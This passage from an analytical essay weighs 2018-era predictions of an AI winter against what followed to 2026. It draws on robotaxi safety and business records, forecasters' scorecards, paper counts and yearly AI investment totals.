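The long tail also makes safety hard to prove. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were safer than people. The US has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be e^(−*rn*), where *r* is that rate. The chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would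 need more than 12 years to drive that far.

This explains why the cars were late, but it doesn't show that they could never work. A car doesn't have to recognise a sofa on the motorway to stop for it. A company can also avoid some rare situations by keeping its cars out of snow or off unfamiliar roads, and it can have a person help when a car can't work out what to do.

The standard safe response can be wrong too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as usual, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after almost any other accident, and an engineer would have been unlikely to anticipate this one.

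### Closures and sales, 2019 to 2024

Piekniewski was probably half joking when he wrote that each death would halve the number of willing venture capitalists, but large investments in self-driving cars continued after the Tempe crash. On 31 May 2018, ten weeks after the crash and three days after his first post, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. Honda promised Cruise $2.75 billion that October. Even Uber's self-driving unit raised $1 billion in April 2019, at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

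Investors became more cautious when the deadlines arrived. In September 2019, three months after Apple bought what remained of Drive.ai, Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value by 40%, from $175 billion to $105 billion. Daimler said that it would spend less on driverless cars. In December 2020 Uber effectively paid the startup Aurora to take its self-driving unit, investing $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota for $550 million the following spring.

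Cruise bought Voyage in 2021. Piekniewski had heard rumours that the price was less than investors had put in. If so, the staff probably got nothing for their shares, because startup investors usually hold preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary ones.

The largest closures came later. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen shut Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, which had about 2,000 employees. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. It had concluded that profitable driverless cars were a long way off and moved its spending to systems that assist a human driver. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the San Francisco accident, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them.

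GM and Ford withdrew even though they were rich companies with other sources of income. This limits the earlier argument for corporate funding, that a parent company can pay for research out of its profits, because the company may still choose to stop. Alphabet could afford to wait and chose to do so.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. Oh reported in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that it was giving 500,000 a week in about ten American cities by March 2026. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that it operated in 15 cities by late October.

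Waymo's progress since the spring has been less even. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the figures the company has to report to the state. Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, about 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than at its previous peak in April. July and August were weak, probably because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. In February, Waymo (2026) had said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. If California stayed at September's level, Waymo's other markets would have to supply about 640,000 rides a week to reach a million.

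The safety figures are the strongest argument against the pessimists. Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. It found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer than human drivers would have had. This implies about 185 crashes where 1,025 were expected, a difference far too large to be chance. The cars also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

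This is a company's study of its own product, and the result depends on how closely the human drivers in the comparison match Waymo in the roads and times they drive. But other evidence supports the result. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, published in late 2024, covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have made. In the California data, Hubbard counted 201 collisions of any kind in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures.

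Deaths are still too rare to support many firm conclusions. By the end of September, Waymo had driven more than 300 million driverless miles, past the 275 million in the RAND calculation. But that calculation assumed no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in some fatal crashes. In one of them, in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo.

It is less clear whether the business will ever repay its investors. Waymo's cars drove nearly 48% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare new areas. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, but according to Hong, the division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million.

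Waymo meets only half of Piekniewski's condition for robotaxis to make economic sense, because it does without safety drivers but still needs remote operators. Its cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in California in that quarter, about once every 206 miles. This help costs much less than he feared. If each stop takes an operator ten minutes, about a dozen people on duty could handle the average load. Putting a safety driver in every car would take about 1,000 people at any moment, assuming the cars average 15 miles an hour. Waymo still has to pay for cars, cleaning, charging and repairs, and judging by the losses, these seem to cost more than the remote staff.

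Investors have been willing to wait. In February they put $16 billion into Waymo at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed another $5 billion. The valuation is higher than Morgan Stanley's reduced 2019 estimate but well below the bank's original estimate of $175 billion.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Waymo's cars use detailed maps and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla's cars use cameras and far less mapping, which makes them cheaper. In 2021, Piekniewski accepted that lidar isn't strictly necessary, because people drive using only their eyes, but he pointed out that people also have brains that build a reliable model of the space around them. He thought Teslas would be much safer with lidar, but that no sensor would enable a car to work out what the people around it meant to do.

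Tesla began a robotaxi trial in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and opened rides without a monitor to the public in January 2026. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务* (刘, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily, reports that the service covered the whole Austin area by June 2026, but with only about 20 unsupervised cars. Texas had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymos. Musk had planned to have 500 cars in service by the end of 2025.

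The distances have since grown quickly from a low base. Tesla said in July that its cars had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised, and *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the total had passed a million by 3 September. On that day Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) put the total at close to two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) by the end of the month. In that quarter, Waymo drove more than 16 times as far in California alone.

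Tesla's safety record is hard to judge. Its head of AI said in July that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers implies that people in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.4 such crashes in 380,000 miles and have none about a quarter of the time, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence of safety. Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors aboard had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, two of which caused minor injuries.

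Tesla's supervised driving software, a level 2 product, had 1.74 million subscribers at the end of September, 67% more than a year before. Subscribers have to watch the road, contrary to what Musk promised in 2016, but they pay for the software anyway. John McDermott predicted in 1984 that disappointed customers would do much the same.

Chinese companies have built services on a scale closer to Waymo's. Baidu said that its Apollo Go cars were giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. The finance chief of Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, told National Business Daily that robotaxi companies benefit from scale because a larger fleet means shorter waits and fewer empty trips. Waymo's experience in California over the summer suggests that this is true only while demand keeps up with the fleet.

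### Piekniewski's dated forecasts

Piekniewski's predictions of November 2019 can now be scored, although one of them is worded loosely.

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none until at least the end of 2023 | Right, with two years to spare |
| Nothing "really usable" by 2025, unless somebody makes a scientific breakthrough | Right about Tesla, wrong about Waymo |
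| Without a breakthrough, nothing for decades except perhaps "heavily geofenced, low speed local services" | Right that services stay within fixed areas, wrong about their speed and size |

His Tesla forecast was good. He made it seven months after Musk promised a million robotaxis within about a year, and many investors believed Musk.

The second forecast comes straight after the remarks on Tesla, so it could be read generously as a claim about Tesla alone. As a claim about the industry, it was wrong, since people took 15 million rides with Waymo in 2025. The forecast's condition about a scientific breakthrough doesn't change this. Driving software improved a great deal in those years, but nobody can point to a scientific breakthrough in the 11 months between the forecast and the opening of Waymo's driverless service near Phoenix.

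His example of a local service was a university campus. Waymo does keep its cars inside a geofence, a boundary on a map that they may not cross. But in one week of October 2026 it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its territory, about the size of Tesla's whole Houston service area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The services aren't slow either. In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to a company announcement quoted by TipRanks.

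His May 2021 prediction was more specific and less accurate. He wrote that Waymo was in no position to expand beyond a few suburbs, because its cars needed good weather, precise maps and constant maintenance. Waymo has since expanded, though it still needs the maps and maintenance. He also wrote that Uber's and Lyft's drivers were "here to stay for the foreseeable future", which has been true so far. Uber handled about 3.5 billion trips and deliveries worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 270 million a week. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would be about 0.2% of that.

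One of his technical judgements also looks worse in hindsight. In 2018 he doubted that anyone still believed in the end-to-end driving that Nvidia promoted. Tesla switched its city driving to an end-to-end network in early 2024.

### Whether failure spread to the rest of AI

Piekniewski cared about self-driving cars mainly because he thought their abrupt failure would finally end the deep learning boom. When he reviewed that prediction in May 2021, he wrote that it had "taken longer than I anticipated", but he was still fairly convinced of it. He thought the self-driving bubble was deflating faster and faster, though he would not yet call it a total bust.

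The next three years were about as good a test of the idea as history provides. Argo AI closed on 26 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks later. Cruise lost its permits in October 2023 and its funding in December 2024, while companies were raising record sums for language models. Two of the three best-known American robotaxi projects had failed, but investment in AI as a whole kept growing.

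His defenders could say, with some justification, that his prediction was never fully tested, because Waymo survived and the dream of self-driving cars did not end abruptly. If Alphabet had closed Waymo in 2020, investors might have concluded that deep learning could not cope with the real world. But he argued that broken expectations drive investors away, and many expectations for self-driving cars were broken. People who had invested in Argo, Cruise or Drive.ai lost money, yet on the whole they did not blame software that writes text, even though both products were called "AI".

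Piekniewski had reasons to expect this. By 2021 he was working at Accel Robotics, a startup that used cameras and AI to run shops without cashiers. He said such a product carries none of the liability of driving a car and has a completely different balance of risk and reward. An investor could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot.

### Did the industry have a winter of its own?

Grunewald concluded in 2023 that self-driving cars had not been through a winter. The cars had clearly failed to meet expectations, and the public had lost interest. But self-driving car companies had raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average of the previous decade, and the number of patents was still rising. Carmakers were also selling more cars with partial automation. Grunewald acknowledged not having found great data, and thought that investment in other kinds of AI might also level off rather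 than collapse when expectations weren't met.

The weakness of this case is that it relies on 2021, which was a very good year for startups of every kind and came before most of the big closures. If investment peaked at $12 billion, any later year at or below $6 billion would meet the test of a 50% fall. Such a year is quite possible, since Argo has closed and Cruise's cars are off the roads.

The self-driving downturn did not last as long as the AI winters described in the usual histories, though. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, two months before GM gave up on Cruise, and its $16 billion round of February 2026 was larger than everything the industry had raised in 2021. Investment returned, but to far fewer companies. Investors who had backed self-driving startups in general in 2018 probably did badly, unlike those who had backed Waymo.

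## Evidence from publicity, papers and expert opinion

In 2018 outsiders looked for signs of a winter in how often famous researchers tweeted, which words appeared in papers and what experts told reporters, because they could not see laboratories' budgets or investors' private doubts. A winter is a decline in both interest and investment, and this public evidence bears mainly on interest, which investment figures do not measure. Such evidence is easy to collect, so anyone who checks enough of it will find some measure that is falling.

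### Andrew Ng's tweets

Piekniewski had the impression that AI's best-known enthusiasts had gone quiet, and he used Andrew Ng's tweets to measure the change. By his count, Ng posted 0.802 tweets a day in 2016 and 0.263 in 2018, a drop of two-thirds. Piekniewski published his post in late May, so the 2018 figure covers less than five months and about 40 tweets. At his 2016 rate, Ng would have posted nearly 120 by then.

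That gap is too large to be chance, but the count doesn't show what caused it. Ng left Baidu in March 2017, and by early 2018 he was running an education company, a company that sold AI to manufacturers, and a new $175 million fund for starting AI businesses. He may well have tweeted less because he was busy, and he had hardly lost faith in AI if he had just raised that much to start AI companies.

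The choice of Ng matters too. Suppose ten researchers are famous enough to be worth counting, and each has a 20% chance of cutting back this much for personal reasons. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A fairer test would have been to pick a group in advance and count them all.

### 16,625 abstracts

In January 2019, MIT Technology Review published a much larger count, Karen Hao's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. Hao (2019) tracked how often particular words appeared each year in the abstracts of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, up to 18 November 2018.

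Hao found three trends. Around 2000, words such as "logic", "rule" and "constraint" gave way to "data", "network" and "performance", as researchers moved from hand-written rules to machine learning. Neural networks overtook other kinds of machine learning after 2012. In the last few years of the data, mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly.

Hao then placed these trends in a longer history, with help from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. In this account, a different technique dominated in nearly every decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos thought the 2020s should be no different. She concluded that the era of deep learning might soon end, though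 nobody could say what would replace it.

The abstracts support this history less than the headline suggests. They go back only to 1993, as Hao pointed out, so the claims about the first three dominant techniques rest on other evidence. For the 1990s and 2000s she found "steady competition" between several methods, which doesn't fit a list in which Bayesian networks dominated one decade and support vector machines the next. Knowledge-based systems were also a symbolic approach, so the change between the 1970s and the 1980s was partly a change of name. Most of the new work on reinforcement learning used it to train neural networks, so it was not a rival to deep learning. That leaves two clear changes in 25 years, too few to show that techniques last about a decade.

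A forecast of this kind could have come true without a winter. Investment in AI rose when researchers abandoned other methods for neural networks after 2012.

Neural networks still dominate the field in late 2026, and the number of people working on them has kept growing. NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, received 4,856 papers in 2018 and 21,575 in 2025. In between, submissions fell only in 2021, by about 4%, so researchers, at least, did not lose interest in the field.

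Paper counts measure how many people are working in a field, not how much they discover. Brooks (2020) complained that attendance at machine-learning conferences had grown about twentyfold while the results had not become much more powerful in practice. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor thought attendance looked fairly consistent with a boom-and-bust cycle, and guessed that many newcomers would find they had no aptitude for anything beyond routine work. If so, conferences could shrink even if nothing was wrong with the technology. The blogger considered the amount of compute researchers used a much more important measure.

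### A hundred times as many people

François Chollet had already seen diminishing returns in 2017. In 2018 he made much the same complaint as Brooks, calling progress the slowest in five years despite a roughly hundredfold increase in the number of people involved since 2014.

Chollet knew the field well, but he was giving an impression and did not say how he measured progress. If he was right, progress per person had fallen more than a hundredfold. Other industries have kept investing for decades despite similar declines. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chip companies kept paying for the research because each new generation of chips was worth more than the research had cost.

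Chollet later turned his doubts into a test, which few other critics did. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for a system that relies on having seen similar ones. For years the results supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and Chollet called this a surprising and important advance.

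### The BBC's "AI autumn"

The best-known collection of expert opinion from the period is a BBC article from January 2020, which contains remarks from eleven researchers, one of them anonymous. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University reported "a general feeling of plateau". Katja Hofmann of Microsoft sensed that AI was moving into a new phase. Yoshua Bengio said certain companies with an interest in exaggerating AI's abilities had somewhat overhyped them.

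Others were more optimistic. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had just left Amazon, thought the industry was still in its "wonder years", and Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind said researchers had only begun to explore what was possible. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook took a middle position, saying that adding data and computing power had brought impressive advances but would not suit every problem, and that systems needed to learn more from less.

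None of the eleven predicted that funding would fall. Their most pessimistic remarks were about artificial general intelligence, which several thought was much further off than companies had implied. Sharkey's phrase "AI autumn" fit that outlook.

The BBC did not explain how it chose these people, so it is unclear whether they were typical. Six of the eleven worked or had worked for Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind or Microsoft, which may have made them more favorable to the industry. Reporters also tend to call people who are known for having a view, such as Gary Marcus, who was among those quoted. Mind Matters' *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?* (2020) quoted the BBC article at length, so a reader who saw both might have thought that two sets of experts were worried.

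In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers they could reach who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 answered. Of these, 67% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and 10% thought the opposite. The survey was too early to test what Chollet and Rieser noticed. A repeat in 2019 would have been better evidence on whether progress had plateaued than any number of interviews, because a proper survey starts with a list of the people to ask.

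### Hinton's denial

In December 2018 Geoffrey Hinton told Wired that there would be no AI winter because AI now ran people's phones, whereas it had not been part of everyday life in the earlier winters. Richard Socher and Andrew Ng had made the same argument about useful products. Its weakness is that expert systems were useful too. Hinton worked part-time for Google, so he was no more neutral than the critics.

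Hinton was right about the winter, but his record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, saying that deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Brooks (2025), in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, observed that more radiologists were needed than ever, though they do use deep learning as a tool. Hinton's expertise in deep learning did not enable him to predict how quickly hospitals would change.

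The optimists and pessimists disagreed less about the science than their headlines implied. The same month, VentureBeat's *AGI is nowhere close to being a reality* quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying there was "still much further to go". Even in the 2020 interview headlined *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything*, Hinton said that this would take a massive increase in scale and "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", and Marcus could have agreed about the breakthroughs.

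Quotations about the limits of deep learning were poor evidence of decline, because researchers in a healthy field also talk about the unsolved problems they are working on. *AI Winter Sets In* noted that leaders in the field knew the technique's shortcomings and that much new research aimed to overcome them.

### How Brooks scores his predictions

Rodney Brooks has kept the best record of any sceptic, because he wrote dated predictions and has reviewed them every year. He had directed MIT's AI laboratory and founded several robot companies, including the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) started from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration.

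Each prediction has one or more labels. "BY 2020" means the event will happen by the end of 2020, and "NET 2021" means it will happen no earlier than 2021. "NIML", or "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Every January Brooks copies the tables, adds comments and colours the dates he can judge. Green means he was right, red means he was too pessimistic and blue means he was too optimistic.

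The table gives six of his 14 entries on AI, with the verdicts from his scorecards.

| Prediction of 1 January 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Academic rumblings about the limits of Deep Learning" | BY 2017 | Right | The date had passed the day before |
| The technical press reports on the limits of deep learning | BY 2018 | Right | Such reports also appear in booms |
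| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right | His example was about AI's limits, not the end of an era |
| Venture capitalists see that they need more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Nobody can date a change of mind |
| An agreed "next big thing" emerges "beyond deep learning" | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | His choice was large language models |
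| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | ChatGPT could draw on past conversations by 2025 |

Eight of Brooks's 14 AI entries give only an earliest date or say "not in my lifetime", so slow progress could never prove them wrong. For example, "no earlier than 2028" is still correct if the product never arrives. These entries did test the optimists of 2018, many of whom expected these things much sooner, but they can't be used to distinguish slow progress from a winter. Brooks saw part of this problem and planned to use a paler blue for events that still hadn't happened years after their earliest date.

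He also grades his own predictions. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted but rely on people behind the scenes, such as robotaxis with remote helpers. A stricter judge might have marked some of those predictions wrong.

The scorecards also contain copying errors. Brooks writes that he has never changed the original columns, but the earliest date for a driverless taxi service in a major city is 2022 in his scorecards for 2020 and 2021, and 2021 in later ones. His verdict would be the same with either date. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks (2026) retired the long tables and settled seven entries before their dates had passed. For example, he marked one entry as a result because he reasoned that no robot would be giving elderly people physical help with several tasks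 before 2028, which is probably right but is still a forecast.

Still, he doesn't always favour himself. He called his entry on venture capitalists stupid. He marked his entry on a conversational agent as a failure because chatbots lack the kind of memory he had in mind, though a more generous judge would have given him at least half a point. He also made a concession in the early settlement of his prediction that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, agreeing to count services that use remote operators.

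The scoring of the entry on the popular press depends heavily on the judge. In January 2020, Brooks thought reporters were not quite ready to declare the era of deep learning over, though Axios and Wired were getting close. A year later, he was persuaded by an Economist article headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in", which is a different and much weaker claim. Hao's article of January 2019 had used almost exactly the words he predicted, so he could have counted the prediction as correct earlier and with better evidence. He had predicted what newspapers would print about deep learning, which could come true even while deep learning did well.

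### Were language models the "next big thing"?

Brooks's most valuable prediction was about the "next big thing", on which he said researchers had already published papers. Brooks (2024) claimed that this prediction had come true, with large language models as the new thing and the 2017 transformer paper as the key paper. He admitted to some luck with both dates.

Some readers objected that a large language model is deep learning on a larger scale, and Brooks's own comments support them. In January 2022 he saw two or three candidates for the next big thing, but noted that all of them came out of "the now tradition of deep learning" and that nothing completely new had appeared (reproduced in Brooks, 2023). By that standard, language models should not have counted as the next big thing in 2024 either. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes them as built on the same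 kind of network, with many more layers.

He has a partial defence. In 2023 he argued that ChatGPT contained many components besides an ordinary trained network, and suggested that one might even class it as "neuro-symbolic", a mixture of deep learning and older, rule-based AI. "Beyond deep learning" could also mean beyond the image classifiers and game-playing systems of 2018. On that reading, he predicted the timing of a new wave of excitement very well. But a reader in 2018 would probably have expected a replacement for deep learning, which has not arrived.

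He also underestimated language models. In January 2021 he listed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities", compared it to a ouija board and wrote that its rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". A reader asked in the comments whether he could at least address how transformers improved with scale. Within six months, GitHub was testing a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on an improved version. When ChatGPT appeared, Brooks said that people were again mistaking a demonstration for a sign that everything had changed, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023). A year later Brooks called language models the indisputable next big thing.

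In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw language models coming. He says he was predicting how fast ideas, hype and products would spread, not what the next idea would be. His record fits that description. He was good at judging how slowly machines enter the physical world, but much worse at judging what software would soon be able to do.

### A winter without a date

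Brooks never put an AI winter in his prediction tables, but in January 2020 he was "very concerned" about what would happen when the deep learning bubble burst, and worried that the end of the self-driving bubble might also hurt AI research. He ended his January 2024 scorecard by warning that there "may be yet another AI winter" just around the corner. He gave no year for it, though he did for most of his predictions about flying cars and Mars.

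The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) prominently featured the line about coats. The line is more quotable than a table of dates, and much harder to use as evidence that its author was wrong.

In the same scorecard, Brooks mentioned early signs that language models had passed the peak of their hype. Two years later, he wrote that popular hype about AI and robotics was at its peak, the craziest he had seen in fifty years, and doubted that the next decade's results would repay the investment. He cannot have been right about the peak both times. In January 2025 he had also thought that larger language models would probably not be much better, and said the world was not on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs. AI programs have not replaced scientists, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 make his remark about scale look premature.

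In March 2025 Brooks published five new predictions for the decade to the start of 2036, and an AI winter is not among them. One concerns the simple artificial neurons used in all deep learning, whose design dates from around 1960. He thinks the cost of training gives researchers a strong reason to replace them, and expects several promising alternatives. But he doesn't expect a clear winner by 2036, and thinks displacing today's methods will take much longer.

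## Evidence from investment figures

If investors leave during an AI winter, the simplest test of the 2018 forecasts is how much they invested afterward. But estimates of investment in 2018 itself differ widely. PwC and CB Insights counted $9.3 billion of venture funding for AI companies that year, while PitchBook, another firm that tracks startups, counted nearly $40 billion.

### Why the totals differ

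Totals for AI investment depend on which companies, investors and countries they include. VentureBeat's *AI startups raised fewer funding rounds in 2019* compares two databases. Crunchbase includes startups with tags such as "machine learning" and "predictive analytics", whereas PitchBook's category covers computer vision and robotic control, among other things. Honda's 2018 promise of $2.75 billion to Cruise would have raised the PwC total by 30% if Cruise counted as an AI company and Honda's money counted as venture funding.

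These choices can change the direction of the trend as well as its size. Crunchbase found that AI startups raised more money in 2019 than in 2018, but PitchBook found that the size and number of deals had fallen. For the United States alone, PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association counted a record $18.5 billion raised by 1,356 companies, up from $16.8 billion raised by 1,281 (VentureBeat's *AI startups raised $18.5 billion in 2019, setting new funding record* (2020)).

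Reports differ on how much PwC's total for venture capital investment in AI startups rose in 2018. Chapman (2019), in *VCs Plowed a Record $9.3 Billion Into AI Startups Last Year*, reported a rise of 72%, which would put the 2017 total at about $5.4 billion. BigDATAwire's *VC Funding for AI Slows, But Don’t Expect Another AI Winter* (2019) gives the same 2018 total but a rise of nearly 10%, which would put 2017 at about $8.5 billion. *AI Winter Sets In* also gives a rise of over 70%, so the 10% figure looks like a mistake.

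PwC's quarterly figures gave BigDATAwire better grounds for concern. Venture funding for AI fell from $2.7 billion in the third quarter of 2018 to $2.6 billion in the fourth and $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2019. At that average rate, funding would have halved in less than five quarters. Close to half of the last figure came from one deal, SoftBank's $940 million investment in Nuro, which makes self-driving delivery vehicles. Without that deal, the decline would have looked much more alarming in May 2019, but the deal also showed that at least one very large investor still believed in driverless vehicles.

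### Companies in trouble

Piekniewski collected cases of AI companies that were losing money or closing. The largest loss was DeepMind's $570 million in 2018, and Piekniewski wondered whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, was committing the sunk cost fallacy by spending more because it had already spent so much. But the loss was less than 2% of Alphabet's profit that year. The small profit DeepMind reported in 2020 is no better as evidence, because nearly all of its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, and Alphabet could make DeepMind profitable by paying it more.

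He was right about Element AI, a Montreal company that he thought had no clear product. In 2019 it raised a "flat round", meaning that its valuation had not risen since the previous round. That is usually a sign of trouble for a startup that has spent several years and a lot of money. In 2020 ServiceNow, a business software company, bought Element AI for a reported $230 million, less than investors had put in.

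The closures of Rethink Robotics, Jibo and Anki also cost investors most of their money. Rethink, Rodney Brooks's company, made factory robots. Jibo sold a talking home robot for about $900, competing with smart speakers that cost a tenth as much. Piekniewski put Jibo's funding at $72 million and said he knew it would fail as soon as he saw the crowdfunding campaign. Together, the three companies had raised roughly $420 million over about a decade, which is about 1% of what private investors put into AI in 2018 alone.

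Ontario's cuts were smaller still, so by mid-2019 the strongest item on Piekniewski's list was probably an admission by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the "honest answer is we have no idea" how the company would make money. Altman had told investors that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. Piekniewski called the company a scam. About two months later, Microsoft promised OpenAI $1 billion.

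Altman's answer was strong evidence that people were investing in OpenAI even though it had no business plan. Piekniewski inferred that they would lose their money, which was a reasonable guess, since most investments of that kind fail. But OpenAI found a way to earn revenue by selling access to language models, a plan it devised without help from a generally intelligent system.

### Yearly totals, 2017 to 2025

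To make the trend easier to follow, all the figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the index annually, using investment data from the company Quid. Total corporate investment consists of private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. Private investment covers AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million.

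| Year | Total corporate investment | Change | Private investment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 53.7 | | 25.7 | |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% | 43.1 | +68% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | 58.2 | +35% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | 73.8 | +27% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | 145.4 | +97% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | 113.0 | −22% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | 104.3 | −8% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | 151.5 | +45% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | 344.7 | +128% |

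Investment figures count against the forecasts of an imminent winter. Private investment in AI more than tripled between 2018 and 2021, the years most relevant to those forecasts. It fell later, in 2022 and 2023.

Quid keeps adding companies to its database, so older totals rise with each edition. Quartz's *Annual corporate investment in AI is 13 times greater* gives the first published figures for the 2022 fall, from $276.1 billion to $189.6 billion. Both are about a quarter below the current figures, but the percentage fall has barely changed, from 31% to 30%. Years can therefore be compared fairly reliably using figures from the same edition, but mixing editions is misleading.

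The totals also exclude public funding, companies' internal research and capital expenditure, and investment in listed companies, according to Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026). The table therefore includes money Google spent on buying AI startups in 2018 but not what it spent on its own AI research.

### Why the pandemic did not bring a collapse

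In early April 2020, Piekniewski wrote in *DeflAition* (2020) that Covid-19 could cause economic havoc on a scale unseen for two centuries. He said supply chains were fragile and "everybody is levered up", meaning heavily in debt. He was certain the downturn would have a huge impact on AI.

This worry was sensible, because startups depend on raising money every year or two and a recession can ruin even well-run ones. But the American recession lasted only about two months, and central banks responded by making borrowing very cheap. The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to almost zero in March 2020.

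Interest rates matter a great deal to startups because most of their profits, if any, lie far in the future. An investor who expects a payment *F* in *n* years and wants a yearly return of *r* should pay at most

*F* / (1 + *r*)ⁿ

A startup expected to pay out $100 million in ten years is worth $39 million today to an investor who wants an annual return (*r*) of 10%, and $25 million, or 36% less, to one who wants 15%. When safe bonds pay almost nothing, investors accept lower returns elsewhere and will pay more for a distant and uncertain profit.

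Lockdowns also moved work, shopping and entertainment online. This raised the profits of the large technology companies that funded much AI research, which left AI in a better position than airlines or restaurants.

Total investment rose by $119 billion in 2020, but that figure overstates the boom. Only $16 billion of the increase was private investment, and Our World in Data warns that a few very large deals can cause a spike in one year. Still, private investment grew by 27% rather than collapsing. Piekniewski had assumed that an economic shock would leave AI short of money, but the government response mainly made money more plentiful for AI companies.

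### The fall of 2022 and 2023

The Federal Reserve raised its benchmark interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023 to fight inflation. Investment in AI fell in both 2022 and 2023.

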